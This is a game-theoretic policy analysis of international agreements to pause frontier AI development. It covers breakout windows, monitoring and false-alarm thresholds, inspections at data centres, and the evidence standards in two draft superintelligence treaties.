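A more dangerous race weakens the leader's threat to restart. With the other values unchanged, restarting is no longer worthwhile once p₂ exceeds about 53%. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a completed pause. At those risks, the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower.

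Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then last until month 10.4. Gan also tries a milder scenario in which a race carries a 28% risk. In that case, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so much less that the countries would stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately.

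A government that says an AI race would almost certainly end in ruin has a good argument for a pause, but it also makes its threat to restart the race harder to believe.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says there is no evidence for the values of survival and control, so the month in which the agreement fails is not a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is firmer because it follows from growing compute, whatever the payoffs are.

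The length of the window depends on how similar the two countries are. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

When countries have equal capability, one that cheats is ahead at once and needs no time to catch up. Gan instead measures the window as the time a cheating country needs to build a decisive lead. If a decisive lead is the progress a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If nine months of progress is decisive, the agreement can last only until month 5.7, and if six months is enough, it can never start. Nobody knows which of these three thresholds is most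 accurate.

The main example has a similar weakness because it treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes it. In the same simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before the leader recovers. Gan acknowledges that this breakout would not be decisive if arriving first were what counted.

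The leader could cheat too. The example gives the follower a fixed window of 12 months to respond to a finding of cheating, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If that window shrinks as it does between equals, the agreement again ends in month 12.4.

Another assumption, that the follower can run its entire usual research programme in secret, works in the other direction. The AI Futures Project estimated far less covert compute than that would require. By the constant-speed formula, a hidden project with a hundredth of the follower's usual compute would do research a tenth as fast and take about 28 months to catch up, assuming it still absorbed the leader's ideas as quickly as the full programme would. The inspector would have more time to respond to such a project, but it would also be harder to find.

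### False findings and the decision to join

In Gan's game every finding is true, so a complying country never suffers a response. To see how much this matters, suppose each country has a 1.6% chance a year of a false finding, the false-alarm rate at the equilibrium cutoff in the running example, and any false finding restarts the race. Let α be the chance that this happens to either country in the rest of the pause. The two conditions become

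m ≥ [ξ − ln(1 − α)] / w

m ≤ (1 − α)(C − R) / η

False findings make the pause less valuable. Deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring, but each country is willing to pay for less of it. At the start of a 36-month pause, α is about 9%, and the last month in which the agreement can be supported falls from month 18.9 to about month 12. At the conventional rate of 5% a year, α starts at about 26% and the agreement cannot begin.

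This comparison holds the detection rate constant for a given amount of spending, although an inspector that accepts more false alarms would normally catch more violations too. On the other hand, it assumes that countries restart AI development after a doubtful finding. As in the earlier discussion of commitment, they have little reason to do so if both believe the agreement has deterred cheating.

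An agreement that imposes penalties must also give states reason both to join and to obey. Suppose a state gains 1 by cheating, whether or not it is detected, membership is worth 0.1 a year more than staying out, and every alarm brings a penalty F. The state obeys if F times the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is more than 1. It joins only if F times the false-alarm rate is less than 0.1.

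At the equilibrium cutoff, with 34% detection, any penalty between about 3 and 6 both prevents cheating and attracts members. With a 5% false-alarm rate, detection rises to 53%, but no penalty works because it would have to be above 2.1 to prevent cheating and below 2.0 to attract members. A harsher penalty deters cheating but also drives away honest states, whereas better sensors help both to deter cheating and to attract members.

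The value of joining may also depend on who else joins. If that value is 0.1 when the agreement covers all frontier AI, and proportionally lower when it covers less, a penalty of 4 would keep honest states out until coverage reached 64%. The first members would need some other reason to sign.

### What monitoring reveals to a rival

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the harm from exposed secrets. Regular reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley warned that this harm could grow as analysis improves, so the country also has to consider what a rival with better AI could learn from stored data years later.

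This harm can be added to η. Suppose better analysis halves the resource cost of a unit of monitoring, from 27 to 13.5, but also exposes secrets, which adds 27 in harm for a total of 40.5. The shortest workable window then rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and the agreement ends before month 6 instead of in month 18.9. The better technology extends the agreement only if the added exposure does less than 13.5 in harm. Both countries have to join, so if they gain equally from the pause, the one with more to hide sets the limit.

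A country could protect itself by handing over less data, but findings would then arrive more slowly for the same spending, which also raises η. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a rival state.

### Other models of restraint

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider agreements that rely on secure processors attached to AI chips. The processors could prove how a chip has been used or block forbidden uses. The paper sets the value of joint compliance at 1, of winning an AI race at U, and of losing one or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

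U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If U is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as a cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. That chance is near 50% if the other side finds out at once, and higher if the cheat has time to build a lead. Gan's shrinking window would raise that chance over time. If U is 2, the limit falls to 56%, so the agreement's stability depends heavily on how much a government wants to dominate its rivals.

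The paper also states that cheating is never worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/U, but its own condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, this threshold is one third rather than two thirds, so compliance is stable over a wider range than the paper states.

Aarne and Petrie point out a trade-off between chips that only report violations and chips that block them. If chips only report, the injured country can respond quickly because its chips still work for any purpose. The cheat's chips do too, so the race that follows may be very fast. Blocking prevents most violations, but a country that gets around the block could gain a large lead while its rival's chips are still restricted. Negotiators who choose blocking would therefore need to ensure that the injured side can unlock its chips within the response window.

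States might pause out of fear of losing control of AI even without monitoring. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control would be harmful enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If it would be less harmful, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the state that is ahead may pause while the other tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, but these are weak evidence of what a government would do in secret.

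In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Each firm can hide its progress for a fixed period. If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint however short this period is, and if the risk is high, they can sustain it however long the period is. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain restraint only if the period does not exceed a maximum, because a firm that cheats builds a lasting lead before its rival notices.

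The maximum tolerable delay can be very sensitive to the risk. If the monthly risk is constant above the safety threshold and the other values match one of the paper's examples, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 in the model's units lengthens the tolerable delay about sevenfold. In Gan's scenario, a more dangerous race could instead undermine the agreement by making the threat to restart less credible. The results differ because a firm that races alone in Fudenberg and Koh's model may face so much danger that it would rather not cheat, whereas a successful breakout in Gan's game still leaves the violator better off than the pause would.

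A modest improvement in monitoring could delay a pause between countries, even if a larger improvement would make one possible. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm decides when to stop permanently and learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When detection is slow, a firm gains little by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped, so both may stop immediately. Faster detection makes waiting more attractive, and if each firm waits for the other to go first, neither stops early. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again, because the rival will see it and follow.

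## Calculating a threshold for an AI agreement

The models can give a numerical evidence threshold for a treaty once someone has chosen the inputs. The calculation here is illustrative because it uses the running example's invented inputs, with a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss.

The first input to vary is the response window, since nobody knows how long a breakout would take with AI.

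### Four response windows

The table compares two rules, each applied once, at the end of the window. The cost-ratio rule is to respond when the posterior probability of a violation exceeds 10%. With a 5% prior, that requires a likelihood ratio above 2.1. The deterrence rule uses the highest cutoff at which a party would not expect to gain by cheating.

| Window in months | Cost-ratio rule: cutoff | False alarms | Misses | Deterrence rule: cutoff | False alarms | Misses |
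| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 2.1 | 6% | 18% | 58 | 0.2% | 67% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 10% | 33% | 9.3 | 1.6% | 66% |
| 6 | 2.1 | 11% | 50% | 3.5 | 5% | 66% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 10% | 67% | 2.0 | 11% | 65% |

With a shorter window, the first inspector misses more violations and the second punishes more innocent states. The false-alarm rates per test understate the difference between windows, because an inspector with a three-month window has to run the test four times a year. Under the deterrence rule, about 36% of complying states would face at least one false alarm a year with a three-month window, compared with 0.1% with a 24-month window.

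The rules diverge because they use better evidence for different purposes. The cost-ratio rule treats the share of states that cheat as fixed at one in twenty, so it uses better evidence mostly to catch more cheaters. Under the deterrence rule, detecting about a third of violations is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Evidence beyond that is more useful for sparing innocent states, so the cutoff rises.

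With a three-month window, the two cutoffs are almost the same. The cost-ratio rule would give the deterrence cutoff of 2.0 if 5.2% of states cheated, which happens to be close to the analyst's 5%. With a 24-month window, the deterrence cutoff is higher, and the cost-ratio rule would match it only if 0.2% of states cheated. With a one-month window, the deterrence cutoff is the lower of the two. The cost-ratio rule then detects only 11% of violations, while deterrence requires a cutoff of 1.3, which produces false alarms against 20% of complying states.

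The deterrence rule suits cases where states weigh the payoffs and the inspector does what it announced, while the cost-ratio rule suits states that would cheat whatever the threshold. Choosing the wrong rule does the most harm when the window is long. Suppose the window is 24 months. If 5% of states are determined to cheat, the deterrence cutoff of 58 leads to a loss of 302 per 1,000 states, compared with 140 for the cost-ratio cutoff of 2.1. If every state can be deterred, the deterrence cutoff leads to a loss of 2 per 1,000 states, compared with 63 for the cost-ratio cutoff.

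An inspector that faces both kinds of state and can commit should calculate both cutoffs and apply the lower one. The prior for the cost-ratio rule should be the share of states that are determined to cheat. If that share is 1%, the cost-ratio cutoff is 11. The inspector would use this cutoff for a 24-month window, and the deterrence cutoffs of 9.3, 3.5 and 2.0 for the shorter windows.

The window may also shrink while the agreement is in force. In Gan's main example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months in the first two years of a pause. If a response took effect at once, the deterrence cutoff would have to fall from 9.3 to 3.3 over the same period. An inspector that kept the original cutoff would detect only about 10% of violations by the end of that period, and a state would gain 0.7 on average by cheating. A treaty with a fixed cutoff could therefore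 stop deterring violations long before it expired.

### False alarms across many sites

At a false-alarm rate of 1.6% per site, an inspector monitoring 200 data centres should expect about three false alarms in every 12-month window. If the sites' readings are independent, the chance of at least one in a given window is 96%. With a three-month window, the inspector should expect 21 false alarms per window, or about 85 a year.

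The number of sites could be higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1.6% each, those would produce 5 to 21 false alarms a year. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, which would mean 160 to 470 false alarms a year. Many of these data centres do no AI work, so an agreement would not need to meter all of them. But as algorithms improve and a violation takes fewer chips, it would need to meter more of the small ones.

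The inspector has a harder problem if an alarm at any site leads to a response against the whole state. Suppose one state owns all 200 sites and would cheat at only one of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 1.6%, the inspector would have to raise the cutoff at each site to about 156, and would then detect only 2% of violations. The highest cutoff that still deters the state is about 35 at each site. With that cutoff, the inspector would respond wrongly against a complying state in 30% of years.

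Better sensors would largely solve this. If they halved the noise, the inspector could deter the state while responding falsely in only about 1% of years.

Moving the chips into fewer buildings might also help, but the inspector would need to keep a separate meter on each part of a building. If one meter covered ten times as many chips, its noise would be about three times as large, assuming independent variation, while the forbidden run would add no more to the reading than before.

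The state could also divide the forbidden run equally among its 200 sites. The best test would then add up all the readings, but the noise in the total is about 14 times as large as the noise at one site. With a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, that test would detect about 2% of such violations. Power readings alone cannot deter this kind of cheating. However, the sites would have to exchange a lot of data, so inspectors could also monitor their network connections.

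### What better evidence or more time buys

The next table applies the deterrence rule to a single site again and compares three improvements for a slow violation and a fast one. A response takes two months at first, so the window is 12 months for the slow violation and 3 months for the fast one.

| Improvement | 14-month breakout: cutoff | False alarms | 5-month breakout: cutoff | False alarms |
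| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.3 | 1.6% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Response takes one month instead of two | 11 | 1.3% | 2.4 | 8% |
| Twice as much evidence each month | 58 | 0.2% | 3.5 | 5% |
| Breakout takes twice as long | 77 | 0.14% | 4.9 | 3.4% |

Doubling the monthly evidence has the same effect as doubling the window, because the error rates depend only on the total evidence collected before the deadline. A second independent reading each month would double the evidence, as would a 29% reduction in noise. Doubling the breakout time slightly more than doubles the window, because the response still takes two months.

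Responding a month sooner lengthens the window by a third against a fast violation but by only a twelfth against a slow one. Negotiators who expect short breakout times should therefore agree on the response in advance, and those who expect long ones should put more effort into sensors.

These improvements are all hard to achieve. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme for monitoring data centres that would require developing special verification hardware and installing it on site. Lengthening the breakout time could mean limiting how many chips may work together, so the parties would give up some legitimate uses in return for a longer warning.

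### Demanding an inspection first

So far the inspector could only respond or do nothing. Many agreements also let it request an inspection of the site, which does much less harm than sanctions if the state is innocent. Suppose an inspection gives the inspector a loss of 0.1, a tenth of the loss from a false alarm. Suppose also that it finds evidence of a violation in 80% of cases where there is one and in 2% of cases where there is none, so a positive finding has a likelihood ratio of 40. The inspection takes a few days, so the inspector can still wait for all twelve readings.

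Let q again be the posterior probability of a violation after the readings. The expected losses are

do nothing: 9q

inspect, and respond only if the inspection finds something: 0.1 + 0.02(1 − q) + 1.8q

respond at once: 1 − q

The inspector should do nothing when q is below 1.7%, request an inspection when it is between 1.7% and 32%, and respond at once when it is above 32%. Without the option to request an inspection, the threshold for responding was 10%, so adding that option more than triples the probability needed to respond at once. With a 5% prior, the likelihood ratio needed to respond at once rises from 2.1 to 8.8.

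The inspector punishes 2.5% of complying states instead of 10% and misses 18% of violations instead of 33%. The loss per 1,000 states, including the loss from inspections, falls from 242 to 146. But the inspector also inspects 40% of complying states, and a treaty may not allow that many visits.

The deterrence rule requires fewer inspections because the inspector has to catch only a third of violations. The next table is for an inspector that demands an inspection when the readings exceed the cutoff and punishes a state only if the inspection finds something.

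| Window in months | Cutoff for an inspection | Complying sites inspected per window | Complying sites punished per window | Inspections a year at 200 complying sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 34 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 2.6% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 8% | 0.15% | 30 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 14% | 0.3% | 113 |

With a 12-month window, the inspector asks for an inspection when the evidence ratio reaches 6.4, which is lower than the 9.3 it previously needed for a response. But it punishes a state only when the combined ratio from the readings and the inspection reaches about 260. Across 200 sites, it would expect about one false response in ten years, instead of three a year.

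Inspections also make the inspector's announcement easier to believe, because the inspector needs less suspicion of the other side to have a reason to act. Without inspections, an inspector free to change its mind would answer an alarm at the cutoff only if it thought that at least one state in 85 cheats. With inspections, it would answer if it thought that about one state in 380 cheats.

These results depend on the share of violations that inspections find. If they found only 40%, perhaps because operators paused forbidden runs in time, the inspector would have to demand an inspection at a ratio of 0.8, when the readings point slightly towards innocence. That would mean about 45 inspections a year at 200 complying sites. If inspections found less than a third of violations, this rule could not deter the state.

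The calculation also assumes that the state lets the inspectors in. If a refusal had no consequences, every violator would refuse, so the agreement needs one of the refusal policies compared earlier.

An inspection may be even more useful at undeclared sites, because there are no meter readings there. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open sources, such as social media posts, to reveal hidden data centres more reliably when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An image of an unexplained cooling plant may be too weak as evidence to justify sanctions but strong enough to justify a visit.

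### Evidence standards in draft treaties

Technical studies of verification often don't cover the decision to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, but they end their analysis at detection and leave it to other research to determine what should trigger a response. Two draft texts that would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) do address this question.

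*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe, published it in November 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a 15-member council. The table compares how the two texts handle a suspected violation.

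| Step | Evidence required | Who decides in the MIRI agreement | Who decides in the treaty draft | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for an explanation | Any concern, even about an ambiguous situation | Any party | Any party | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Inspection of a suspected site | "Credible information" | The council, by consensus | The council, by majority | Access within 24 hours of the council's call |
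| Call for sanctions, or an order to give up hardware | A finding that a violation occurred | The council, by consensus | The council, by majority | None |
| Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | "Credible evidence" | Any member state, with later review by the council | Any member state, with later review by the council | None |

The evidence standards for an inspection and for a military strike are worded almost the same, and neither text gives a probability or defines "credible". In the running example, readings with a likelihood ratio of 6.4 justified an inspection, but punishment required a combined likelihood ratio of about 260. If officials apply the same threshold to both, they will either inspect too rarely or attack too easily.

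Both drafts put other limits on the use of force, which they call "Protective Actions". Such actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. These requirements make a hasty attack less likely, but they concern the alternatives to force and the scale of the action. A state that had tried sanctions without success could still attack on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, if it considered that evidence credible.

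The standard may be even lower than it looks. Both texts allow force against a state that "imminently intends" to start forbidden work, and intentions are harder to prove than power consumption. The treaty draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser then only has to show that a training run was too large, which can be done by counting the computation it used.

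For chips that the inspectors already monitor, both drafts reverse the burden of proof. The operator has to switch the chips off if verification cannot give enough assurance about what they are doing. The cost-ratio rule supports a low threshold for this step, because leaving chips idle is a modest and reversible loss. But the loss would grow if ordinary meter noise often left the inspectors in doubt.

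Who judges the evidence may matter more than how the text describes it. In the MIRI agreement, the council consists at first of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* adds that it may never have other members. Since an inspection needs consensus, either country could refuse an inspection of its own data centres by vetoing it. The other country would lose inspection as a middle step, but the agreement would still allow it to use force on its own judgement.

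In the treaty draft, the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto, and the other ten members are elected. An accused state therefore cannot block an inspection on its own, although it can object to individual inspectors. Many of the voting members may have little stake in the dispute, the problem Roberts described in large agreements.

The MIRI agreement's later review of Protective Actions has a similar weakness. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, the council could condemn the attack only with American consent. Under the treaty draft, a majority could condemn it.

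Both drafts also limit inspections to 20 a year in each country, though the council can change this limit. For two countries with 100 monitored sites each, the combined limit of 40 would cover the five false demands a year in the example with a 12-month window and the 30 with a six-month window, but not the 113 with a three-month window. The number of inspections a treaty needs therefore depends heavily on its breakout time, and a fixed limit could become too low as the window shrinks.

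The deadlines are shorter than those in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI develops quickly, and say even this may be too long. They hope fast rulings will persuade governments to wait for the council's decision before using force.

In the running example, saving five days would lower the false-alarm rate under the deterrence rule by about half a percentage point with a three-month window, but would hardly matter with a 12-month window. Most of the delay comes from collecting enough evidence to raise a concern, and no procedural deadline shortens that. The council could also cause delay, because the articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for its decision.
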